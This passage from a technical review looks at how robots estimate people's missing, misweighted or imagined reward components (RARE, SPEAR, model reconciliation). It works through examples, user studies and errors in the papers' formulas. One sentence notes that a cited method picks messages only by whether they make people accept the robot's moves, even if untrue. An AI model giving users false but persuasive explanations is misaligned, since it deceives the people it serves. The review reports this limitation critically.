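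Suppose that, in this example, people who know about at least one exit choose the better direction 90% of the time, and those who know about neither choose at random. We allow for mistakes because a single wrong step would otherwise rule out the correct candidate. The person then takes two steps to the left.

| What the person knows | Likelihood of two steps left | Probability, if all four were equally likely at first |
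|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1% |
| Only the 100 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1% |
| Only the 10 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 75% |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 23% |

There is about a 98% chance that this person doesn't know about the reward of 100. If they had gone right, the robot could not have told whether they knew about both rewards or only the 100, because people go right in either case. RARE can only detect that someone is missing a component if not knowing about it changes what they do.

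The estimate also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a person who knows about both rewards should choose the 10 if the 100 is at least 22 steps farther away. A robot that ignored discounting would wrongly conclude that the person did not know about the 100.

### The scoring rule

The percentages in the table come from dividing each likelihood by the sum of all four, which is Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities. Tabrez and colleagues propose a different rule, a softmax:

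P(o_i | s) = exp(P(T | o_i)) / Σ_j exp(P(T | o_j)).

Here T is the person's observed sequence of actions, o_i is a candidate and s is a state in the robot's planning model. Since a likelihood is between 0 and 1, its exponential is between 1 and about 2.72. The softmax therefore ranks the candidates correctly but gives them almost equal probabilities.

Suppose two candidates have likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.0001, so the person's behaviour is 200 times more likely under the first. Dividing each likelihood by their sum gives the first candidate a probability of 0.995, but the softmax gives it only 1.0202 / (1.0202 + 1.0001), or about 0.505.

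Watching for longer can make the softmax less certain. The likelihood of a sequence is a product of probabilities, so it shrinks with every action. The next table shows this for a correct candidate that gives each observed action a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one that gives it 0.5.

| Actions observed | Likelihoods | Correct candidate, softmax | Correct candidate, dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
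| 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.35 and 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.12 and 0.000001 | 0.53 | 0.99999 |

Applying the softmax to the log-likelihoods would solve this, because exp(log p) = p, so the rule would then match the last column.

Another problem is that the left side of the formula is the probability of an observation in state s, but s doesn't appear on the right. An observation is only informative if its probability depends on the state, for example on whether the person knows about the 100. Taken literally, then, the formula would never change the robot's beliefs. Tabrez and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of which reward function the person is following, so they probably intended the formula to be read as that estimate rather than as the probability of an observation.

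### Deciding when to speak and what to say

The robot has to decide whether its help is worth interrupting the person. RARE treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here, the comprehension features are hidden. The robot can make ordinary moves in the task or tell the person about a component, which changes that component's feature from "unknown" to "known".

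In the two-exit grid, learning about the 100 is worth up to 90 points to someone heading for the 10. If the penalty for interrupting were 60 points, the robot should speak only when the chance that the person lacks this component is above 60/90, or 67%. Dividing the likelihoods by their sum gives a chance of 98%, so the robot speaks. Using the softmax gives 64%, so the robot stays silent and the person leaves with 10. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change what the robot does even though both rules rank the candidates correctly.

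To choose what to say, the robot runs trial simulations, known as rollouts:

1. It simulates the person's estimated policy from the current state to the end of the task and adds up the true reward.
2. For each component that the person seems to lack, it simulates someone who knows that component as well and adds up the true reward again.
3. It picks the component that leads to the highest total, as long as this beats the total from step 1.
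4. It fills in a sentence template, which warns the person that their action will lead to failure in a certain state because of a certain reward.

The printed algorithm doesn't quite do this, because line 24 appears to assign its variables backwards. When a new total, r_c, exceeds the best so far, r_π, the line copies r_π into r_c instead of copying r_c into r_π. The "best so far" therefore never rises, and the algorithm ends up with the last component that helps at all. Suppose a grid has exits worth 10, 40 and 100, and the person knows only about the 10. If the algorithm tries the 100 and then the 40, they will be told about the 40. The error doesn't show up in the two-exit grid because only one component is missing there.

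Even with that line corrected, the algorithm considers only one new component at a time, and some gaps in a user's reward model require two. Suppose the user doesn't know about the reward of 100 or about a pit that carries a penalty of 200. The short route to the reward crosses the pit, and a longer route avoids it.

| What the robot tells the person | What the person does | True reward |
|---|---|---|
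| Nothing | Goes to the 10 | 10 |
| Only the 100 | Takes the short route through the pit | −100 |
| Only the pit | Goes to the 10 | 10 |
| Both | Takes the longer route to the 100 | 100 |

Neither fact helps on its own, so the robot finds nothing worth saying. Testing pairs of components would solve this case but would need more simulations.

### The Sudoku study

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people aged 18 to 30, all with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each played a version of Sudoku with a robot arm on a six-by-six board, using blocks in six colours. The person and the robot worked at the same time, each filling the three rows nearest to them. A row could contain each colour only once, and two blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally.

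To make a move, people put a block in a waiting area and did a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt. They could then place the block on the board or put it back. Once on the board, a block had to stay there, and the game ended if it made the puzzle impossible to finish.

The researchers defined three reward components: the row rule, the touching rule and winning. That gives eight candidate reward models. People who were about to make a fatal move heard a warning that depended on their group. Ten heard only that the move would lead to failure, and ten also heard which rule they would end up breaking. The other six never needed a warning.

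Afterwards, everyone rated the robot on seven-point scales. The table gives the p-values for comparisons between the group that heard reasons and each of the other groups.

| Rating | Compared with warnings alone | Compared with no warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | below 0.009 | 0.013 |
| Intelligence | 0.225 | 0.003 |

Ratings of the robot's sociability did not differ significantly between groups. The reasons made a clear difference to ratings of helpfulness. The result for intelligence is weaker, because the group that heard reasons differed significantly only from people who had heard no warnings. Those people had heard none because they made no fatal mistakes, and they had less opportunity to see what the robot knew. In their walk-through, Tabrez and colleagues write that reasons made the robot seem more intelligent than warnings alone did, but the difference between those two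 groups was not significant.

The two groups differed most in how their games ended. Eight of the ten people who heard only warnings went on to make a fatal move, compared with two of the ten who also heard a reason. The paper gives no significance test for this, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Tabrez and colleagues had not expected this result, having thought that people who heard no reasons might only take longer.

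People's comments help explain the difference. Several in the group that was given no reasons wrote that they hadn't trusted the robot because the move looked fine to them. Of the two who failed despite hearing a reason, one was too absorbed in the game to take in the warning, and the other had come to see the robot as a rival.

The study shows that people are more likely to heed a warning that comes with a reason, but it doesn't test whether RARE identifies the right missing component. Both groups had the same robot, and the paper doesn't compare RARE's estimates with what people believed. The researchers had also trained the robot on every solution to the puzzle. A program with that knowledge could spot a fatal move and name the rule it would break without estimating anyone's reward model.

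### Missing rules or missing foresight

Before the game, the researchers taught the players the rules and checked their understanding with one-move puzzles. The players therefore knew both constraints from the start, which makes it doubtful that they were missing a reward component.

A player who knows every rule can still make a fatal move by failing to look ahead. Suppose the row below has a red block at its left end, and the three leftmost cells of the new row are still empty. The new row needs a red block, but the first two cells touch the red block below, so red has to go in the third. Putting another available colour there may break no rule at that moment, but it leaves nowhere for red to go.

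RARE has no candidate for this because its candidates differ only in which rewards the person knows, so it would attribute the mistake to a missing rule. The resulting message could still help, because "you will break the touching rule" describes what will happen later. One participant wrote that the robot had taught them "to think of moves ahead", which suggests that the warning improved their planning. Another wrote that the robot had made them question their understanding of the game, so some players may have forgotten a rule or become unsure of it, perhaps because the multiplication problems distracted them.

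The type of mistake can help distinguish these explanations. A player who doesn't know the touching rule will sometimes put two red blocks side by side, while one who knows it but doesn't plan ahead will avoid that and still get stuck later. The study doesn't report how often each happened. A stronger test would be to leave one rule out of the instructions for a random half of the players and check whether the robot identifies that rule as missing only for them.

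The same confusion can arise in the two-exit grid. Suppose the 10 is three steps away, the 100 is five steps away, and the person plans only three steps ahead. They will go left even if they know about both rewards. To find out whether they don't know about the 100 or just don't plan far enough ahead, the robot could watch where they go when they start within three steps of both exits. If they know about the 100, they will go to it.

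Other researchers have built limited planning into their models of people. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models someone who plans a little, acts and then plans again, so they can fail even with the right goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends this model to people who also confuse similar goals or take actions they didn't plan. Both models infer goals rather than reward components, but RARE could include limited planning by giving each candidate a planning depth. With three possible depths, the Sudoku game would have 24 candidates instead of eight. The designer would still have to choose the depths, since behaviour alone can't separate a reward function from a way of planning, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

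### Too many candidates

Each new component doubles the number of candidates, and each candidate needs its own policy. The number of states the planner must handle also doubles, because it includes every pairing of a world state with a combination of comprehension features. A grid with 1,000 cells and eight components has 256,000 such pairs. Tabrez and Hayes, in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that RARE easily becomes unmanageable unless the reward is simple.

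We could avoid this training by removing some of an agent's existing component values, but the remaining values would still describe an agent trained on the full reward, as they did when we hid the careful driver's crash value.

Tabrez and colleagues suggest several other remedies, such as assuming that people already know certain components. If everyone knows seven out of ten, only eight candidates remain instead of 1,024. But if someone doesn't know one of those seven, the robot will attribute their mistakes to something else.

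Another option is to consider only some of the candidates. For example, the designer could assume that users are missing no more than one or two components.

| Components | All candidates | At most one missing | At most two missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 (as in Lunar Lander) | 256 | 9 | 37 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 |

This works well for people who know the task, but a beginner may lack many components at once, in which case none of the candidates would be correct.

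The designer could also merge components. The four-part version of Lunar Lander has 16 candidates instead of 256, but it combines landing and crashing, so it can't represent someone who knows about the landing bonus but not the crash penalty. Finally, the robot could treat similar states as one. This would make each policy easier to learn but wouldn't reduce the number of candidates.

*Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) states that RARE can correct a single poor action but is slow and gives explanations that lack context. SPEAR, a later system from the same laboratory, concentrates on wording the correction. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) acknowledges that SPEAR's advice gets worse if the estimate of the person's reward is poor.

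### Later estimators

A system can avoid a long list of candidates by tracking what the robot has told the person. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) does this for a treasure hunt in which drones search an area and recommend routes to a human player. Players learn where treasure is likely to be only from the drones, so the system assumes they still believe whatever the last message implied.

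When new sensor readings change the recommendation, the system compares the old plan with the new one. It measures the difference in expected reward, D, and the difference in route, T, which gives more weight to changes near the player. The value of explaining the change is

V = max(α·D, β·T, γ·D + κ·T),

where the designer sets the four constants, and γ is not the discount factor here. The drones explain themselves only if V is higher than the cost of interrupting. Ten graduate students compared this rule with other timings by watching recorded games. According to Tabrez, they gave it the highest average rating for usefulness, ahead of explaining every time or at regular intervals.

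This approach needs only one model of the player, but it depends on the player hearing and accepting each message. It would have been wrong about the Sudoku player who missed the warning, and it can't detect what people don't know at the start of a task.

*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to infer team members' beliefs from their actions while they work. But it looks for differences in how they prefer to carry out a task, which might cause errors in a medical team, rather than for missing rewards.

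A more general approach replaces the yes-or-no features with weights. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) taught people how a delivery robot makes decisions. The robot gains reward for recharging and loses it for crossing mud and for each action it takes. People watched it choose routes and then predicted its route on new maps. The method assumes they know everything about the task except the three weights.

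To represent what a person might believe, Lee and colleagues use a particle filter. Each particle is one possible set of weights, and the filter works as follows:

1. It starts with many particles spread over the possible beliefs.
2. Each demonstration or wrong answer divides the possible weights in two. If the robot takes two extra actions to avoid mud, for example, mud must cost at least as much as two actions.
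3. Particles on the side that fits the evidence all count equally. On the other side, they count for less the farther they are from the dividing line.
4. When a few particles come to dominate, the filter draws a new set that favours the better ones. If the evidence strongly conflicts with all of them, it starts again.

The robot then chooses demonstrations that should correct the beliefs the person probably has. When someone answers a test wrongly, the robot shows them the right answer, gives another demonstration and tests them again. In a user study, this approach reduced the reward lost through wrong predictions by 43% compared with a baseline. That figure measures how well people learned, not how closely the particles matched their beliefs.

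In this model, a missing component is a weight of zero, so the filter needs no separate list of subsets. But it can be hard to tell a missing component from one that someone underestimates. Suppose a person predicts that the robot will go straight through the mud instead of taking two extra actions to avoid it. They may think that mud carries no penalty, or that its penalty equals that of one and a half actions. A map with two equally short routes, one of them muddy, could distinguish these beliefs. Someone who thinks mud carries any penalty will choose the dry route, while someone who gives it no weight will have no reason to prefer either. The test may need repeating, since someone who gives mud no weight could pick the dry route by chance.

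*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used the same filter to plan a fixed series of lessons about two simulated robots. Some people also saw wrong routes and had to correct them. Narayan sorted people by how they reasoned and found that those who worked out what the robot was rewarded for made the best predictions. But if someone has only memorised a habit, such as "it goes around yellow squares", a set of reward weights may predict their answers without describing what they believe.

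*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which the person knows the right reward and the robot has learned an incomplete version. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations to resolve the uncertainty. The user study compares this with giving people no guidance and with letting them watch the robot's behaviour. A robot can check which of its own weights its training data leave uncertain, but it can't inspect a person's weights this way, so a coaching robot has to rely on what people do and say.

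## Correcting wrong weights and wrong beliefs about particular situations

RARE looks for reward components that a user doesn't know about. But a user may know every component and give one the wrong weight, or know that fire is dangerous without knowing which corridor is burning. Three other methods, all forms of model reconciliation, address such errors. They explain by finding and correcting differences between the user's model of a task and the system's.

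### Estimating weights from one disagreement

Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, consider a person who has to approve a system's decisions and sometimes proposes a different one. They assume that the person knows all the reward components but may weight them differently:

R(s,a) = Σ_c φ_c·R_c(s,a).

If the system chooses action a_sys and the person prefers a_user, the person's weights should make a_user at least as good. Many sets of weights would do this, so the method picks the set closest to the system's own:

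minimise Σ_c |φ̂_c − φ_c|

subject to Q^φ̂(b,a_user) ≥ Q^φ̂(b,a_sys), with no weight below zero.

Here φ_c are the system's weights and φ̂_c are the estimates of the person's weights. Q^φ̂ is the action value under the estimated weights, and b holds the system's current probabilities for facts it can't observe directly.

The software searches by drawing random sets of weights, keeping the best and drawing new sets near them. For each set, a planner recalculates the values of the two actions. For this search, Kraske and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The printed penalty formula appears to contain a mistake, since it would favour a large gap between the two values in either direction, but the constraint shows what they intended.

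The example is a repair firm with two repairpeople and three locations. The firm pays for each trip and pays a penalty if a fault lasts three time steps. At the fifth step, all three locations have faults, and the system sends both people to location 1. The user suggests sending repairperson 1 to location 2 instead. The system's weights are all 1, and the method estimates the user's weights as follows.

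| Component | Reward | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting fault at location 1 | −250 | 0.680 |
| Lasting fault at location 2 | −125 | 1.007 |
| Lasting fault at location 3 | −125 | 1.000 |
| Sending repairperson 1 | −5 | 0.999 |
| Sending repairperson 2 | −4 | 1.000 |

According to this estimate, the user treats the first penalty as about 170 instead of 250. The user then sees a message that they "seem to value the penalty at Location 1 at 70%" of the system's figure. They can say whether the message helped and propose another action.

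The user may not have had any weight wrong. Repairperson 2 fixes any fault with probability 0.9. If the two attempts are independent, sending repairperson 1 as well raises this to between 0.98 and 1, which saves at most 0.1 × 250 = 25. At location 2, repairperson 1 would have at least a 0.8 chance of preventing a penalty of 125, which is worth 100 or more. This rough calculation ignores timing and whether the customers are at home, but Kraske and colleagues say they used a suboptimal planner for this example, so the user's plan could have been better under the system's own weights. If it was, the method's explanation would still be that the user undervalues location 1.

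### Why one disagreement can't fix the weights

The driverless taxi in the earlier example scores the ring road 7 points higher than the town route. Suppose a passenger prefers the town route, and changing the weights doesn't affect how the taxi drives afterwards. Any one of these errors would make the two routes equally good.

| Passenger's error | Difference for that component (ring road minus town) | Weight that makes the routes equal | Change from 1 |
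|---|---|---|---|
| Undervalues the goal | +12 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Overvalues fuel | −9 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| Doesn't know about safety | +7 | 0 | 1 |
| Overvalues time | −4 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

The method chooses the first row because it needs the smallest change. When the component values are fixed, the smallest correction is to the component with the longest bar, unless that would make its weight negative. A passenger who worries about fuel and one who has never heard of the safety reward would therefore both be told that they undervalue the goal.

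The size of the error is uncertain too. The estimated weight is the one that makes the two actions equally good, so it gives the smallest error that could explain the choice. A passenger who gave the goal a weight of 0.1 would also prefer the town route, but the method would still estimate 0.42.

Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many weights can lead to the same action and that their estimate can be poor, especially when the user's weights are far from the system's. They suggest several rounds of explanation and feedback. They present the repair example as a proof of concept and report no user study.

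Research on robots that learn what people want offers ways to ask better questions. *CRED* (2026) keeps a range of possible weights, as Lee and colleagues' particle filter does. It selects sets of weights that differ as much as possible, works out the behaviour each would produce, and asks people about the differences. In the user study of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people answered ten questions about their preferences for each of two tasks, and the system updated its estimate after every answer. In both papers the robot tries to learn the right reward from the person, but a coach could use the same approach to find out what a passenger believes, as with the choice between a muddy and a dry route in the delivery example.

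Naming the component in question may also help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that the learned reward improved on average only when the robot told people which features it was unsure about. However, only five of the twelve participants preferred this approach, and another five preferred watching the robot's behaviour.

Asking more questions about weights won't help a user who has a false belief about the world, because people's feedback reflects such beliefs too, as Shaheen, West and Zhang point out in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026). For example, a user who thinks repairperson 2 never fails would see no point in sending a second person to location 1, whatever the penalty for that location.

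### Correcting the reward in particular places

A weight applies to a component everywhere, but the visitor in the burning building needs a correction for particular places. SPEAR, which Tabrez and colleagues described in a 2021 preprint and expanded in a 2025 journal article, adds a correction U(s) to the person's reward in each state:

R_updated(s) = R_user(s) + U(s).

If the visitor gives a cell in the centre hallway a reward of 0 and entering it actually costs 100, then U is −100 for that cell. SPEAR chooses its message as follows:

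1. It estimates the person's reward function from their past actions and what it has already told them.
2. It simulates the route they would take and adds up the true reward. If the total falls to a threshold that the designer has set, it marks the state where this happens.
3. It works out which route the person would take if they knew about the marked states.
4. It looks for a short description that covers the marked states and avoids the new route.

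In the published algorithm, every simulation in the second step follows the person's original plan, so SPEAR can miss a fire on the route they would switch to. The simulated people replan after each message, so SPEAR can warn them again.

Like RARE, SPEAR attributes every poor choice to the person's reward function. Tabrez and colleagues also assume that people understand the descriptions and can find a better plan once they know the rewards, and that the effects of actions don't change while the system gives advice.

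### Finding words for the correction

SPEAR builds its messages from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests with a description attached, such as "X is in the central hallway". It can also combine several tests with "and". Let x_j be 1 if the message uses predicate j and 0 if it doesn't. SPEAR then solves this problem:

minimise Σ_j c_j·x_j + L·Σ_k Σ_j v_kj·x_j

subject to Σ_j u_ij·x_j ≥ 1 for every marked state i.

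The coefficient c_j can be the length of predicate j's description. The number u_ij is 1 if predicate j covers marked state i, and v_kj is 1 if it covers step k of the safe route, which the person should take. L is a large penalty. The constraint makes the message mention every marked state, and the second sum discourages warnings about the safe route.

Suppose there are two fires in the centre hallway, one by the lift and one by the copier, and the safe route takes 12 steps through another corridor. With L = 1,000 and a cost of 1 per word, the options are:

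| Message | Words | Covers both fires? | Safe steps covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The building is on fire" | 5 | Yes | 12 | 12,005 |
| "The centre hallway is on fire" | 6 | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| "The area by the lift is on fire" | 8 | No | 0 | Not allowed |
| The lift warning plus "The area by the copier is on fire" | 16 | Yes | 0 | 16 |

SPEAR chooses the second message. It overstates the danger if parts of the hallway are clear, but the visitor doesn't need to go there.

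Sometimes every message that covers the fires also covers part of the safe route, so the score exceeds L. SPEAR then penalizes the overlapping steps in its own copy of the reward and searches for another route, which may be longer but easier to describe. It repeats this until it finds a usable message or determines that none exists.

An earlier method, published by Hayes and Shah in 2017, looked for the shortest description that matched a set of states exactly. Tabrez and colleagues report that it takes 60 to 120 seconds with 10 predicates, and that its running time grows exponentially. On maps where the first attempt succeeded, SPEAR chose from nearly 10,000 predicates within 50 seconds. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of predicates, although maps that needed several attempts took longer. SPEAR is faster partly because it solves an easier problem, since it accepts inexact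 descriptions and checks in advance where each predicate is true. The number of predicates can itself grow quickly, as 14 basic tests can be combined in 16,383 ways.

Tabrez and colleagues also simulated escapes on a 25-by-25 grid, with a reward of 100 for an exit, −100 for fire and −1 for each step. SPEAR's messages substantially increased the total reward, even when the simulated people moved in the intended direction only 85% of the time. They planned well and understood every message, so these results show what the method can achieve when its assumptions hold.

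### Two studies of SPEAR's messages

The 2025 article adds two online studies that use the same five tasks: two about navigation, two about rescuing people from a fire, and one about a robot clearing a table.

The first study had 12 participants, all graduate researchers in AI or robotics. After choosing an action, they saw the best action and ranked three messages that could have led them to it. One message gave the coordinates of the good or bad states, one described them exactly in words, and one used a simpler, less precise description. For the table task, the exact message was a warning against throwing away the red cereal and the purple cereal, while the simpler one referred only to "cereals".

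The simpler descriptions generally ranked best on measures such as usefulness, comprehension and mental effort, and nine of the 12 people said they would choose them for further tasks. Exact descriptions did worse than coordinates on some measures in the first navigation task and all measures in the second, but better on most measures in the other tasks. Because participants already knew the right action when they ranked the messages, the study measured which wording they preferred but didn't test whether it would have changed their decisions. The researchers also used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes independent ratings, even though each person ranked all three messages.

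The second study compared SPEAR's simpler descriptions with step-by-step directions. Its 38 participants, 19 in each group, came from an online recruitment platform. They chose an action, received a message and chose again. GPT-4 wrote the directions using descriptions from people in the first study, and experts checked them.

| Measure | Reward descriptions | Directions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
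| Tasks with the correct action, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.74 | 0.157 |
| Tasks with correct knowledge of the situation, out of 5 | 4.11 | 1.82 | below 0.0001 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.009 |
| Mental load, out of 7 | 3.56 | 2.73 | 0.076 |

People who read reward descriptions trusted the system more and knew much more about the situation, partly because the descriptions contained the facts the researchers asked about and the directions didn't. For immediate decisions, the directions worked about as well and may have been easier to follow. The article's abstract says that SPEAR can reduce cognitive load, but that claim is based on the rankings in the first study. In the second study, people who read reward descriptions reported a higher load on average, though the difference wasn't significant.

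Knowing where the hazards are should help most when the directions no longer apply, such as when someone starts from a different room. Neither study tested this. They also didn't test whether SPEAR can work out what a particular person believes, because everyone in a group received the same message for each task.

### Learning which facts remove confusion

Chakraborti and colleagues introduced model reconciliation in 2017, assuming that the system already knew the user's model. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, predict whether a person will find a robot's move understandable after hearing certain facts, without modelling the person's beliefs.

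Their example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute but sometimes makes a detour to station 1. A new employee doesn't know that the station is where the robot recharges and where it has fragile boxes inspected. The method has four steps:

1. The designer writes a list of messages, each stating a fact about the robot's task.
2. Observers watch the robot after reading some of the messages and mark each move as understandable or not.
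3. A decision tree, which is a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, learns to predict these labels from the move and the messages.
4. For a new user, the system chooses the set of messages M that minimises C(M) + α·Σ_i (1 − ℓ(i,M)).

C(M) is the penalty for giving the messages. The prediction ℓ(i,M) is 1 if the user would understand move i after reading the messages and 0 otherwise. α sets the penalty for leaving a move unexplained. Suppose each message has a penalty of 1, α is 3, and the robot takes a fragile box to station 1.

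| Messages | Cost | Confusing moves left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fragile boxes need inspection at station 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same rule, and this box is fragile | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The system would give only the rule. The decision tree in the study predicted that the rule alone would be enough, presumably because people could infer that the box was fragile. A method that listed every difference between the two models would have included both facts.

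The messages can concern rewards, the effects of actions, the discount factor or the starting situation, so the system doesn't have to determine whether someone is confused about the reward or about the world. But it must assume that the observers had beliefs similar to the new user's. Sreedharan and colleagues also assume that the order of the messages doesn't matter, that the robot and user share a vocabulary, and that the robot represents the task in at least as much detail as the user does.

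The researchers first tested the method with simulated users on three small grids, changing three facts at random in each user's model, and found that decision trees could learn the labels. They then recruited 45 people online for the warehouse task. Each person watched eight runs and read one of seven messages before every run except the first. The researchers removed seven people who had found nothing strange in the first run, and trained a tree on the labels from the other 38.

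The tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data left out of its training. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in a separate test, people marked only about 7% of the moves as hard to understand, so a program that always predicted "understandable" would have been right about 93% of the time. On that test, Sreedharan and colleagues report a precision of 0.9637 and a recall of 0.9568, but don't say which label these figures describe. If they describe "understandable", the tree missed about half of the confusing moves, and a robot using it would have said nothing about them.

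The study tested whether people's labels were consistent enough to learn from, not whether the chosen messages helped new users. Sreedharan and colleagues also note that the method doesn't require messages to be true, since it selects them only by whether they make people accept what the robot does.

### Users with different beliefs

A single decision tree works poorly if users are confused about different things. In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) therefore sort users into types by which messages they need, and train a model for each type. When a new user labels the robot's moves, the system uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of that user's type.

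In a test of this approach, 40 people supervised a simulated rescue robot. Each person received one of five inaccurate descriptions of the task, each corresponding to a type of user. Some descriptions included penalties that weren't in the robot's reward function. Half the participants then received explanations for the type the system had classified them as, and the others received explanations meant to satisfy all five types.

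| Average result | Personalised | For all types |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 101 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Moves still unexplained | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Final quiz, out of 4 | 3.45 | 2.6 |

All three differences were significant. These results are better evidence than the 2019 study provides that the messages help users. However, the researchers created the five types themselves and trained the system on simulated members of each, and real users may not fall into such clear groups.

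Collecting labels for every task is also laborious. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) instead uses a language model to compare the user's question with the robot's information about the world and predict where they differ. This can reveal, for example, that the user is asking about an object missing from the robot's information.

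### Choosing between the methods

| | Kraske and colleagues | SPEAR | Sreedharan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The user knows every component and differs only in the weights | The user's reward is wrong in certain states, and the system has a good estimate of it | Earlier observers had beliefs similar to the user's |
| What the user provides | One alternative action | Past behaviour that the system can observe | Nothing, if others have already labelled the robot's moves |
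| Output | A weight for each component | A description of states with good or bad rewards | A set of facts from a prepared list |
| Human testing | None | Wording of messages | Consistency of people's labels |

The choice matters for someone like the driver who stays behind the stalled lorry because she believes that the car always clears it. Kraske and colleagues' method would estimate her crash weight at 0.25, since 82.8 − 0.25 × 7.2 = 81. The explanation she received would be that she undervalues crashes, although she values them correctly. SPEAR could show her that there is a bad reward in the right-hand lane. She would probably swerve, but she might still believe that the car could clear the lorry. Sreedharan and colleagues' method could give her the fact she needs, that the car has an 8% chance of hitting the lorry, but only if the designer had put that fact on the list and earlier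 observers with the same belief had found it helpful.

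## When users imagine components that do not exist

RARE can reveal a reward that users have never heard of, and Kraske and colleagues' method can show users that they undervalue one. Neither can represent a user's belief in a reward or penalty that the task doesn't contain, such as the belief that the agent in the tank game earns reward for staying healthy.

### Outside the list of candidates

Let C be the set of true components and C_user the set that a person believes in. The person's reward model is

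R_user(s,a) = Σ_{c∈C_user} w_c·R_c(s,a),

where w_c is 1 for a true component that the person values correctly. A component in C but not in C_user is missing, and one in both sets with the wrong weight is misweighted. A component in C_user but not in C is imagined. A user has therefore imagined something whenever C_user is not a subset of C.

RARE's candidates are the subsets of C, with every weight equal to 1. The robot can't infer a reward model outside this list, however long it watches. Changing the weights doesn't help, because any weighted sum of the true components is zero in a cell where they are all zero. No weights could reproduce a hazard that someone imagines there.

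Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that RARE "estimates only missing rewards" and does not consider imagined ones.

The designer could add some imagined components to the list, but can't tell from the true reward which ones to add. With two real rewards and ten conceivable hazards, each of a fixed size, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 candidate reward models. A user could still believe that there is an eleventh hazard, or that one of the ten has a different size.

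### Two people who walk to the smaller reward

In the two-exit grid, the left exit gives a reward of 10 and the right exit gives 100. Suppose there is no discounting and no penalty for walking. A person who walks to the left exit could have either of these reward models:

- They don't know about the 100.
- They know about both rewards but imagine a hazard with a penalty of 120 that blocks every route to the right exit.

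For the second person, the right exit is worth 100 − 120 = −20. Both people go left, and an estimator limited to subsets concludes that neither knows about the 100, so the robot announces it.

| | Doesn't know about the 100 | Imagines the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going left | 10 | 10 |
| Value of going right before the message | 0 | −20 |
| Value of going right after the message | 100 | −20 |
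| Choice after the message | Right | Left |

The second person has learned nothing and still loses 90 points.

Leaving out this candidate also makes the robot too confident. In the earlier calculation, where people chose the better direction 90% of the time, two steps to the left gave a 98% chance that the person didn't know about the 100. Adding the person who imagines the hazard as a fifth candidate, equally likely at first, lowers that chance to 56%. With the earlier penalty of 60 points for interrupting, the robot should speak only if the chance is above 67%, so it would speak with four candidates but not with five.

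Suppose the person takes two more steps to the left after the robot's message. Someone who accepted the message and imagines no hazard would do this only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), compared with 81% for someone who imagines the hazard. If the list includes the fifth candidate, these two steps raise the probability that the person imagines the hazard from 43% to 98%.

Without that candidate, the robot could miss what those two steps mean. The candidates' probabilities always add up to 100%, even when every candidate predicts the person's behaviour badly. If the robot assumes its message worked, it believes the person knows about the 100, so it has nothing more to tell them. If it judges by their behaviour instead, it may announce the 100 again.

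If the person heard the message, believed it and planned far enough ahead, their persistence shows that not knowing about the 100 can't be the whole problem. These conditions may not hold, since one Sudoku player missed the robot's warning and several others distrusted it.

Even if all those conditions hold, the robot can't determine what the person imagines. Any imagined penalty above 90 on the way to the right exit would keep them going left, and so would an imagined bonus above 90 at the left exit.

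### Imagined rewards that leave no trace

Some imagined rewards don't change people's behaviour. Suppose someone believes that they gain 30 points for entering the right half of the grid and lose 30 for leaving it, whether they step back or take the exit. They expect the gain and loss to cancel out if they take the right exit, so it is still worth 100 points to them. They will always choose the same exit as someone with the correct reward model.

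Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the general form of such rewards:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. In the example, it is 30 in the right half and 0 everywhere else, including after either exit, and γ is 1. If a person adds F to the true reward, every action value in a state changes by the same amount:

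Q_new(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

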